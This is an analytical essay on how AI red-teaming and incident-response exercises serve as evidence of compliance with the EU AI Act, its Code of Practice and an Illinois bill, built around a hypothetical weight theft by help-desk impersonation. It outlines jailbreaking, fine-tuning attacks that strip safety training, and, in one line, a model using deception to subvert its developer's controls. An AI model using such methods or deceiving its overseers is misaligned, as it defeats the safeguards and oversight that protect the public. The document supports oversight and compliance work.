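# Red-teaming and incident-response exercises as evidence of compliance with AI safety rules

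## The exercises, the duties and what each can show

Developers of advanced AI models look for weaknesses by staging simulated attacks, known as red-teaming. In some, testers try to get dangerous instructions out of the model or to defeat the safeguards that should stop it from giving them. Others target the company, its staff and its computers, because an intruder could steal the model. Developers also run incident-response exercises, in which they rehearse how they would detect, contain, report and recover from a real attack or a dangerous malfunction.

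Companies run red-teaming and incident-response exercises to learn from them. Laws also call for some of these exercises, as do safety frameworks, in which developers publish how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. A developer can therefore now give the results to a regulator or an auditor as evidence that it meets its obligations. Whether the results are good evidence depends a great deal on the exercise and on the exact wording of the obligation.

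In a hypothetical case, a developer hires an outside team to spend two weeks trying to steal its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The team succeeds once. One tester calls the company's help desk, poses as a contractor and persuades a staff member to reset a password. The contractor's account has access to a server that holds a copy of the weights, and the team copies out a harmless marker file that the company had left there as the target. The company then closes that route.

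### Four kinds of exercise

The simulated theft is an example of security red-teaming, a simulated attack on a company's people, buildings, networks and software, carried out with its permission. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes under real-world conditions. The telephone call is part of the method, since NIST's security control on red-teaming, as reproduced on the website ATO Pathways, covers deception by email, by telephone and in conversation as well as technical attacks. The testers are usually professional intruders, whose skills may not be enough to test an AI company. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy paper on sabotage of AI systems, points out that traditional red teams know how to break into infrastructure but typically lack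 expertise in attacks on machine learning, while machine learning specialists may lack the tradecraft of a state intelligence service. The exercise produces an account of the testers' route, which the company can check against its own logs.

Weight theft is the natural target for an exercise because stolen weights could, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, circulate without any of the developer's mitigations. The report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but this is only partly reassuring because a careful thief leaves little to document. The lack of documented thefts also leaves outsiders with almost no real incidents from which to judge a company's defences, so they have to rely on simulated ones.

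Model red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make an AI model behave dangerously or to defeat its safeguards, in order to find weaknesses. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, drew on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, and found that most such exercises follow the same steps. The organiser gathers a group, gives it access to the system, invites it to elicit bad behaviour, and analyses the results to fix the model and test later ones. Testers usually work by typing a prompt, reading the reply and trying again. They usually look for a broad range of problems, whereas teams trying to steal a model's weights have one goal. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, describes the primary objective as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface".

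The statement "we red-teamed the model" can describe very different exercises. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 works on AI red-teaming, 38 of them on manual exercises and 190 on automated ones. Participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, and the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some exercises produced free-form notes and others a completed template.

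The testers' instructions also shape what they find. Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions and rewrote each to name one of three harms at one of three levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to an AI attacker, which prepared 100 attacks from each and tried them on five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Instructions that named the risk very broadly or very precisely produced more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined the harm. The effects may differ in size or direction with human testers. But testers asked to look for one sort of harm will mostly report that sort, and a reader who sees "no serious findings" without the instructions cannot tell which harms they looked for. Feffer and colleagues call such results uninterpretable.

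The two remaining exercises test the response to an incident. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through their decisions in an invented incident without operating real systems. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), the standard NIST guide, describes people with roles in an emergency plan sitting in a classroom while a facilitator presents a scenario and asks questions. Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report, which records what went well and what needs to change. The invented developer might gather its managers, lawyers and engineers and tell them that the weights have appeared on a file-sharing site. The discussion would show who believes they have the authority to shut the service down, but it would not test whether the shutdown works.

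That requires an operational drill, in which staff carry out the response, such as revoking access or shutting down a service. Terms for this kind of exercise vary. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Exercise Descriptions* applies "drill" to a supervised activity that usually checks one specific function in one organisation. Grance and colleagues use "functional exercise" when staff perform their duties in a simulated environment, and reserve "test" for measuring whether a system works in conditions as close as possible to real ones, for instance by cutting its power. An AI company that times its engineers as they actually revoke the contractor's access combines elements of all three. The drill also produces an after-action report, but this one is backed by clock times and system logs, which are harder to dispute than recollections of a discussion.

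### Where red-teaming came from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, an early nineteenth-century Prussian war game in which red pieces stood for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency began using red teams against classified US computer systems in the 1980s, and commercial "tiger teams" did similar work for companies in the 1990s. AI red-teaming reached a wide public in August 2023 at the hacker conference DEF CON. Singh and colleagues recount that organisers there invited participants to look for 21 kinds of vulnerability in models from eight major developers. That October, President Biden's executive order on AI defined AI red-teaming as organised testing that looks for "flaws and vulnerabilities in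 an AI system", often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. This definition concerned the AI system and would not obviously have covered a test made by telephoning a help desk. President Trump has since revoked the order.

Some in the older red-teaming profession dislike what "red-teaming" has come to mean. Majumdar and colleagues argue that it was a way of questioning a whole plan, including people and procedures, and that AI companies have narrowed it to looking for flaws in a finished model. Whichever meaning is preferred, this creates a problem for compliance, because a rule that asks only for "red-teaming" lets the developer choose between very different amounts of work.

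### Penetration tests, benchmarks and audits

Three other forms of assessment are easy to confuse with red-teaming. One is the penetration test, in which assessors, typically working under specific constraints, try to defeat a system's security features, according to NIST's *penetration testing* entry. A penetration test of the invented developer's storage server might have shown that too many accounts could read it, but the testers would not have phoned the help desk. Security red-teaming also tests the organisation around the server, including whether its defenders notice anything. The difference is one of degree, so a buyer should read the scope (the systems, methods and period that an exercise may cover) before trusting the label.

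A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model gets the same tasks, so that scores are comparable and another laboratory can repeat the measurement. Red-teamers instead change their approach as they go, and their findings depend on who they are. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated attacks make this distinction less clear. It also cites the developer Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative evaluation. If one team reports forty successful attacks against one model and another team reports ten against a second, the second model is not necessarily safer.

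An audit compares what a company does with a standard. The auditor reads documents, interviews staff and checks samples, and may never attack anything. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list red-teaming, penetration testing and structured third-party audits as separate methods for checking whether AI companies meet security standards. They want audit protocols to test what a company has actually implemented as well as its paperwork. Three of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells red-teaming and auditing to AI developers, as the paper discloses. At the invented developer, an auditor would ask for the testers' contract, their report and the record of the repair, and then decide whether these satisfy the rule. The red-team report is evidence the auditor can use, but it is not itself an opinion on compliance.

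### Process duties and outcome duties

Such an opinion has to start from what the rule requires. A process duty requires an organisation to do something, such as run a test, whatever the result. When Grance and colleagues wrote their guide, NIST required US federal agencies to exercise or test their contingency plans and incident response at least once a year. An agency whose exercise went badly had still met that requirement. An outcome duty requires a result, such as adequate protection against theft of the model. Testing alone can't meet it, however extensive. A company that never tested anything could in principle meet it, but would have trouble showing that it had.

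In practice, commitments mix process duties with outcome duties. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' published commitments, quotes one framework that promises security red-teaming "to reasonably simulate relevant threat actors seeking to steal the model weights". This is a loose process duty, since the developer decides which actors are relevant and what counts as reasonable. The framework then gives robust safeguards as the purpose of the exercise, and robustness is an outcome. The assessment did not accept that the exercise would establish robustness, although a reader could easily take the framework to mean that. It gave the developer 10 per cent for proof that its containment measures would suffice, and remarked that red-teaming gathers evidence more than it proves anything. That seems right, and it applies well beyond this framework.

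### What the simulated theft supports

The hypothetical developer can now present three facts to a regulator: the exercise took place, the testers got in once, and the company closed the route they used. Each fact is supported by different documents and is relevant to different duties.

The easiest thing to establish is that the exercise took place, which the contract, dates, agreed scope and testers' logs can show. That is enough if the duty is to simulate a theft of the weights once a year. If the duty is to simulate relevant attackers, the scope also matters. If the company had forbidden telephone calls, the two-week exercise might have found nothing, but the contract and dates would have looked the same. Even with calls allowed, two weeks is short compared with the time a state intelligence service could spend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers commit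 to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. This exercise may be a fair imitation of a cybercrime syndicate. The fact that the company held an exercise is not evidence of whether it is adequately protected against any attacker.

The successful theft is evidence that the company's defences were inadequate. It shows that a route existed and that the defences did not stop this team on that day. Two weeks without a successful theft would have shown much less, because either strong defences or weak testers could explain that result. Nobody knows how many other routes there were or whether a real thief had already used this one. The testers cannot answer the second question, which would require checking the company's old logs. A single success also does not settle whether the defences were legally adequate, since "adequate"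 need not mean impregnable. Under a pure process duty, the theft matters only because it makes the exercise harder to dismiss as a formality.

If the rules also require a company to correct the weaknesses that a test reveals, the repair is evidence that it did so. Under FEMA's exercise programme, organisations record areas for improvement and corrective actions in an after-action report and improvement plan, and FEMA's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020) adds that the actions should be specific, measurable and time-bound. But a plan that gives a corrective action an owner and a deadline doesn't show that anyone carried it out. Repairs also differ in what they protect. The engineers may have removed one contractor's access to the server, which closes the path that the testers happened to take, or the help desk may now ring people back before it resets any password, which makes the same trick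 harder to use against every other account. A retest, a second test that checks whether a repair works, would show whether the old route is shut and, if the testers may vary their approach, whether a similar one is still open. Majumdar and colleagues would also have companies verify that a fix has not introduced new problems, and they write that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" without this sort of tracking and verification.

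If the retest goes well, the company has met its duties to test and repair, and attackers have one fewer route to its weights. Whether the weights are adequately protected still depends on the routes that nobody has found. A good record in such exercises would be some evidence about those undiscovered routes if companies with good records suffered fewer thefts and intrusions. Gekker and colleagues list whether they do among the questions that AI security research still needs to study.

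## What AI rules require and what an exercise can satisfy

The EU's AI Act makes model red-teaming a legal duty in its own right. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", which means much the same as model red-teaming. The article applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the subject, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

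### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

A developer breaks the testing duty if it runs no tests or keeps no record of them. Bad results don't break the duty, because the article sets no score for the model to reach. Suppose the invented developer's red-teamers get its model to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, and the company writes this down. It has conducted and documented adversarial testing, as the article requires. But the tests must have the purpose of "identifying and mitigating systemic risks", and a regulator could cite those words against a test arranged to find nothing, for instance by keeping the testers away from biology.

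The pathogen result does matter under the EU AI Act's other duties for the same companies. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and track and report serious incidents without undue delay. The result is evidence that the company has left a risk unmitigated. The same red-team report can therefore satisfy the testing duty and count against the company under the mitigation duty. A company that cites the report to show that it tested the model can hardly object when a regulator uses it as evidence of an unmitigated risk.

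Article 55 does not mention simulated attacks on the company itself, so the simulated theft of the weights does not directly meet any of its requirements. A company that had never staged such an attack would not be in breach for that reason alone. The simulated theft is evidence about whether the company's cybersecurity was adequate, and that evidence is unfavourable until the company repairs the weakness it exposed.

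The article doesn't mention tabletop exercises or operational drills either. A drill might help show that a company could recognise a serious incident and report it in time, but the duty is to report real incidents, so a company with an excellent drill record would still breach it by reporting one late.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not specify what counts as state-of-the-art testing or adequate security. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives more detail. The Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that Article 55 covers, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter,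 and Meta is not on the Commission's list.

Signatories promise to evaluate each systemic risk with methods that are at least state of the art. The Code's examples of such methods include red-teaming, benchmarks, question-and-answer sets, and studies of how much a model helps people with a harmful task. Other provisions make it difficult for a company to run benchmarks and leave out red-teaming, though this list alone would allow it. The evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which a fixed benchmark can hardly provide. They must also assess whether the safeguards hold "under adversarial pressure". The Code's examples are jailbreaking, in which a user words requests to get round the safeguards, and fine-tuning attacks, in which an attacker retrains the model to remove them.

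The more a developer relies on safeguards to show that its model is safe, the harder testers must try to break them. The strength of the model's refusals matters less if the developer argues that the model knows too little biology to help anyone make a weapon. If the developer concedes that the model knows enough but argues that it will refuse to help, testers need to attack those refusals broadly and in depth. This seems a sensible way to fit the exercise to the claim, and it gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a reason to ask what the developer's case for release depends on.

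The Code also sets standards for the quality of testing, which a bare duty to "red-team" leaves largely to the developer. Testers should have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk they are testing for. They should have adequate access, including, as appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and their methods should at least match those of the people likely to misuse the model. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for designing, running and analysing most evaluations. A half-hour session like those Feffer and colleagues found, with no further work, would fall well short. These conditions apply to the full risk assessment that a signatory carries out before release and after certain material changes. Between full assessments, the signatory may run lighter, automated evaluations that need not meet them.

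Outside evaluators must take part in the full assessment, with two exceptions. A company may do without them if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that already counts as a safe reference, or if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but sets no limit on the share of income an evaluator may get from one customer before it counts as dependent.

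#### Security under the Code

For security, each signatory first names the attackers its defences should stop, which the Code calls its Security Goal. The goal must cover insiders and outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months to work, a budget of up to €1 million and substantial attack infrastructure already in place, but no existing access to the company. The signatory then adopts measures to meet the goal and obtains assurance that the measures meet it.

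The Code lists "frequent red-teaming" among the measures for obtaining that assurance, so the simulated theft fits more clearly under the Code than under the Act. The Code also lists regular reviews by independent outsiders where the company's own expertise is inadequate, bug bounties (rewards for people who report security flaws) and periodic integrity tests of staff. But it doesn't define "frequent", and it requires red-teaming only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". A signatory may also replace red-teaming with another measure that achieves the same objective if it justifies the choice to the AI Office.

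The Code's objective for red-teaming is to validate the controls on network and physical access and to identify gaps in security. The invented case suggests that the AI Office should be sceptical if a company argues that continuous automated scanning does this well enough, because a scanner would not have made the telephone call to the help desk. The Code lists email filtering as its measure against deception of staff, but that would not have stopped the call.

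A reader can measure the exercise against the Security Goal. A team of ten that spent two weeks on the simulated theft would have had far less time than the group the Code describes. If the team succeeded anyway, the company was very probably not meeting its goal at the time, unless the testers had an advantage that the outside group lacks, such as a contractor's account the company gave them at the start.

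A signatory can escape the security commitment altogether for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

#### Response exercises and the regulator's view

The Code requires a security team that watches for alerts and handles breaches "in a timely and effective manner", and it sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. It does not name tabletop exercises or operational drills among its measures, so a signatory that has never held one has not broken any express term. But a drill can be evidence that the team would respond quickly and effectively, and before the first real breach it may be the best evidence available.

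Signatories report to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. For model evaluations, the report must contain all the results relevant to understanding the risks, and explain how the company ran and scored the tests and what access and resources the testers had. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. An official could use this material to work out which harms the testers had looked for, and so judge how much weight to give a result of "no serious findings".

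The AI Office may learn much less from security red-teaming. The Model Report must describe the Security Goal, the defences and how the defences meet the goal. It must also include any available reports from independent outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows, but it need not include the findings of an internal security red team. If the invented developer's own staff had carried out the simulated theft, the AI Office might read that the company red-teams frequently but, unless it asked, not learn that the testers had reached the weights. Some caution is reasonable because a full account of how to break in would be useful to a thief, but the regulator still sees more of the evidence about the model than of the evidence about the company.

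The public sees even less. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove anything that would weaken their defences or reveal sensitive commercial information.

### What following the Code establishes in law

The Code creates no legal obligations of its own. The European Commission describes it as guidance for meeting obligations the Act already imposes. A company that skips a promised red-team exercise therefore does not automatically breach the Act, but it weakens its chosen method of showing compliance.

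Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a company may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European standard written at the Commission's request) is available. A company that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means it counts as compliant with the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The article attaches no such presumption to a code, and adherence to the Code of Practice is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

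Much of the practical value of signing the Code comes from how the Commission enforces the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains that for companies that adhere to the Code, enforcement will focus on whether they keep to it. Other companies must explain how their own measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures and accounting for the gaps. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. So a developer that refuses to sign and does no security red-teaming can still expect to have to explain what it does instead.

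As a signatory, the invented developer could use the records of its simulated theft to show that it carried out one of the Code's assurance measures, and an official checking adherence to that measure might reasonably be satisfied. But the official could not conclude that the company's cybersecurity was adequate under Article 55, because the records also show that the testers reached the weights.

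The Commission promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith during the first year, even if they had not yet put every measure in place. That period ended on 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The AI Office began to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) lists the Office's new powers to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office prefers to start with technical discussions with the company and to use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough.

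Of these powers, access for evaluation most changes the value of a developer's own red-teaming, because it lets the European Commission test the model itself. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act contains the basic power, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it works. The Commission may ask for access to the model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, including access beyond what the company's employees have. It may also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. This matters especially for red-teaming, because a company that could watch the tests could prepare its model for the next round.

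The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. In judging their independence, it must consider, among other things, whether they have had a contract with the company, or with any other AI developer, in at least the preceding twelve months. Under the regulation, such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify them. A strict ban might have left very few candidates, because developers are likely to hire people with these skills.

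These evaluations concern models. Access to the hosting infrastructure could well reveal security weaknesses, but the regulation's articles on evaluation contain nothing about simulated attacks on a developer's staff or offices. To judge whether a caller could talk the help desk into resetting a password, the Commission will probably keep relying on the developer's documents and on exercises the developer has arranged.

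A Commission evaluation can also have consequences that a developer's own test does not have by itself. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024), the Commission may request risk mitigation where its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if the case is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage, and an infringement appears likely at first sight.

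#### The first requests for information

The Commission's best-documented step under these powers so far is a set of information requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and model training. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

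Mondaq's legal commentary *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) separates the requests into one set on safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and another on copyright and summaries of training data. According to the commentary, the copyright set went to more than 30 companies, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about security. The commentary also dates the requests to 29 August, which cannot be right for all of them if Borak reported them three days earlier. In October the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in an interview that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

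These requests let the Commission obtain red-team reports that the Code does not oblige a company to send. It can require documents and any further information it needs to check compliance with Article 55, and Mondaq notes that an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine. If the invented developer replied that it conducts regular security red-teaming but left out the successful theft, the Commission might regard the answer as misleading. Employees could also reveal the omission. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel through which people who work with AI developers can report possible violations.

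### American laws and the duty to follow one's own framework

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their own plans for managing severe risks and to carry them out, rather than listing the exercises that developers must hold. Illinois legislators have worked on a bill that would add a yearly independent audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, filed on 19 May 2026, would require some AI developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework from 1 January 2028. The requirement would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The wording of a final law could differ.

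The framework would have to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards, protecting unreleased model weights, and responding to critical safety incidents. The list doesn't mention red-teaming, tabletop exercises or drills.

An exercise that the law does not require can still become compulsory. Suppose the invented developer writes in its framework that an outside team will try to steal its weights every calendar year. Because the developer has a legal duty to comply with its framework, a year without a simulated theft would be a breach of state law. The voluntary commitment has become a process duty whose content the company chose.

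The strength of that duty depends on the framework's wording. If a company promises a four-week attempt each year, with telephone deception allowed, anyone with access to the contract and the scope can check whether it took place. A company that promises red-teaming "as appropriate" could do very little and probably still argue that little was appropriate. The promise to "reasonably simulate" relevant attackers, in the framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, falls somewhere between.

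This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company with a precise and demanding framework takes on more legal risk than a company with a vague one, even if both do the same work. The amendment sets no minimum amount of testing that would correct for this. It does require a developer to review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. The company could drop its yearly simulated theft, but it would have to publish the revised framework and explain the change.

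For the same reason, auditors should be careful about using old promises as evidence. OpenAI promised regular safety drills in its 2023 framework, and Anthropic promised in an earlier framework to run exercises to check its readiness for incidents. Under a law like Illinois's, such promises would bind a company only while they remained in its framework. To know whether a drill was compulsory in a given year, an auditor would need the version that applied that year and the dates of any changes.

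The amendment also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how they manage them. Large developers also may not mislead people about their compliance with their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. This rule could apply to a company that falsely claimed to have held an exercise, and perhaps to one that advertised its red-teaming while concealing that the testers had succeeded.

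The definition of a critical safety incident limits what response exercises could show. Theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If the invented developer rehearsed its response to finding its weights on a file-sharing site, it would be preparing for something that might not yet be a critical safety incident under the bill. The rehearsal would still be relevant to any commitments the developer made in its framework about securing the weights. A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls can also qualify as an incident, but not if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, so the company would not have to report an incident just because its red team provoked such deception.

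#### What the Illinois auditor would have to assess

The Illinois General Assembly's text would require a large developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first comes within the rules, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment must not depend on the result.

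The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the bill's section on framework duties. If there are material deviations, the report must describe and explain them and include any recommendations for improvement. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has appointed senior people to carry out the requirements and given them enough power to do so. The report must also state who took part in the audit, what conflicts of interest they had, how they worked and what kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results.

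If the invented developer has promised a yearly simulated theft, the auditor has to find out whether it happened as described. Cutting the exercise from four weeks to two might be a material deviation. The theft's success would not be a deviation if the framework promised only to hold the exercise. It would matter if the framework also promised that no outside group of a certain strength could reach the weights, or that the company would repair serious weaknesses within a fixed time.

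The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good enough, so a company could faithfully follow a weak framework and receive a favourable report. The auditor has some room for criticism when assessing internal controls, and might conclude that the people who ran the exercise had no authority to make anyone act on the results. But the amendment doesn't require the auditor to test a model or attack a network, so a clean audit doesn't establish that the weights are safe.

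The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. These precautions are easy to justify for a report that explains how to steal a model, but they could make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's reasoning later.

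Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. Details of a simulated theft would be obvious candidates for redaction, so the public might learn that the company had held the promised exercise but not how far the testers got.

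Before each release, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which third parties were involved. If the company red-teamed its model as part of an assessment under its framework, the summaries should include the main results.

#### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that signed it would not break the law merely by failing to hold an exercise. If the company falsely told the public that it had held one, a rule like the Illinois prohibition on misleading statements could apply, because that prohibition covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk wherever it says it.

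The accord would probably not replace the Illinois duties either. The amendment lets a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent, but that document must require independent audits. A voluntary undertaking does not seem to meet that condition.

### The rules compared

The table shows where an exercise is compulsory and where it is only useful evidence of compliance. The Illinois entries describe the May 2026 amendment.

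| Rule | Model red-teaming | Security red-teaming | Tabletop exercises and drills | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Compulsory, with a written record; also evidence about whether the developer has mitigated the risks | Not mentioned; evidence about whether cybersecurity is adequate | Not mentioned; limited evidence about readiness to report incidents | The Commission, if it asks |
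| Code of Practice | One of several listed methods, but hard to avoid where the case for release rests on safeguards | Listed as a frequent activity, though a signatory may substitute an equivalent measure | Not named; evidence about whether the security team can respond quickly and effectively | The AI Office receives model results and available external security reports, and can ask for internal security findings; the public may see summaries |
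| Illinois amendment | Not mentioned; compulsory if the developer's framework promises it | Not mentioned; compulsory if the framework promises it | Not mentioned; compulsory if the framework promises them | The auditor sees the necessary material; the state and the public receive a redacted audit report |

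## What a red-team result on a model proves

A developer that red-teams its model under the EU rules gets a written result, and it would most like to show a regulator that the testers found nothing serious. Suppose the invented developer has strengthened its safeguards since testers got its model to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. It now hires six outside testers to try again, posing as users with no training in biology. Each works for 40 hours, 240 in total, and none gets usable instructions. The developer tells the AI Office that "independent experts confirmed that our safeguards are effective".

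The six testers failed in 240 hours of work on one version of the model, but the developer's claim covers everyone who might misuse the model for as long as it stays on the market. How far the result supports the claim depends on a series of choices, each of which can make the tested model so different from the one in use that the result no longer applies.

### From the threat model to the written claim

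The organisers start with a threat model, which describes who the attackers are, what they want and what they can do. *Comparison requires valid measurement* divides it into a rule for what counts as a successful attack, the range of harmful requests attackers might make, and the conditions they work under, including their resources and knowledge. The invented developer chose novices who type in English and want one kind of help. If no attack succeeds under that threat model, the AI Office learns little about trained biologists, people who write in other languages, or requests for help with chemical weapons. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing covers only English.

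The category of harm that testers are told to look for can affect the result nearly as much as the model they test. In the 2026 simulations by Feffer and colleagues, changing the harm named in the instructions changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model. They conclude that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that its instructions never mentioned. In security red-teaming, the testers and the host company agree on the scope of the test beforehand in written rules of engagement. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a paper that compares the two fields, finds that AI red-teaming has not yet shown the same commitment to coordination.

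The record also has to identify the version of the model, including its weights, its system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message) and the setting for the randomness of its replies. The same weights can behave differently under another prompt or setting. Further training can change the model much more. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, describe research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to undo a model's safety training, and even harmless examples weakened it. If the invented developer lets business customers train their own copies, the 240 hours of testing don't apply to those copies. They may not apply to the developer's next update either. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's communications regulator, recommends a new assessment after every major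 development, ideally including one after release.

Products usually add other safeguards around the model, such as filters that check requests and replies. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's own exercises, describes the aim as imitating real attacks on complete systems. Testing the whole system is sensible, but it limits where the result applies. The filters may have stopped the six testers where the model itself would have answered. If the filters run only in the developer's own app, the clean result does not cover a customer who reaches the model another way.

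The Code of Practice says testers should have adequate access, but their access varies in practice. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and found that testers usually worked through a programming interface, though experts sometimes received a version without safeguards. A failed attack is more informative when the testers had extra access. If testers who could see exactly why a filter blocked each request still couldn't get past it, an outsider who sees only the refusal probably couldn't either. A failed attack is less informative when access was restricted, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red teams with limited access or resources frequently miss flaws. A clean result also doesn't apply to attackers who gain access that the testers never had. For instance, the 240 hours of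 typing prompts are no evidence of what a thief could do with stolen weights.

The total number of hours also needs explaining, because 480 people working half an hour each would spend the same 240 hours, but none of them would have time to develop a difficult attack. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, crowdworkers and visitors to public events spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to elicit, which left harder areas untested. In longer engagements, testers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content, one interviewee told Ofcom, so the second half of each tester's 40 hours may have been less productive. Another interviewee said that red-teaming struggles to match real attackers, who may spend hours on a conversation that an evaluator cannot feasibly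 imitate.

Someone then has to grade the replies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* distinguishes an ideal expert's verdict from the actual judge's. The actual judge may be a person, another AI model or a program that searches for certain words, and is often highly imperfect. Feffer and colleagues' 2026 simulations used an AI model to score each reply out of ten and counted six or more as a success, so a different threshold would have produced different success rates. One developer told Ofcom that its software had classified pictures of belly buttons as sexual content. False alarms like this waste time, but a missed harm is worse for anyone relying on a clean result. In the pathogen exercise, a grader with no laboratory experience could mistake a dangerous reply for a useless one. The grading standard also has to fit the threat. If the graders counted only complete instructions as a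 success, their result would not apply to a user who needed help with a single step.

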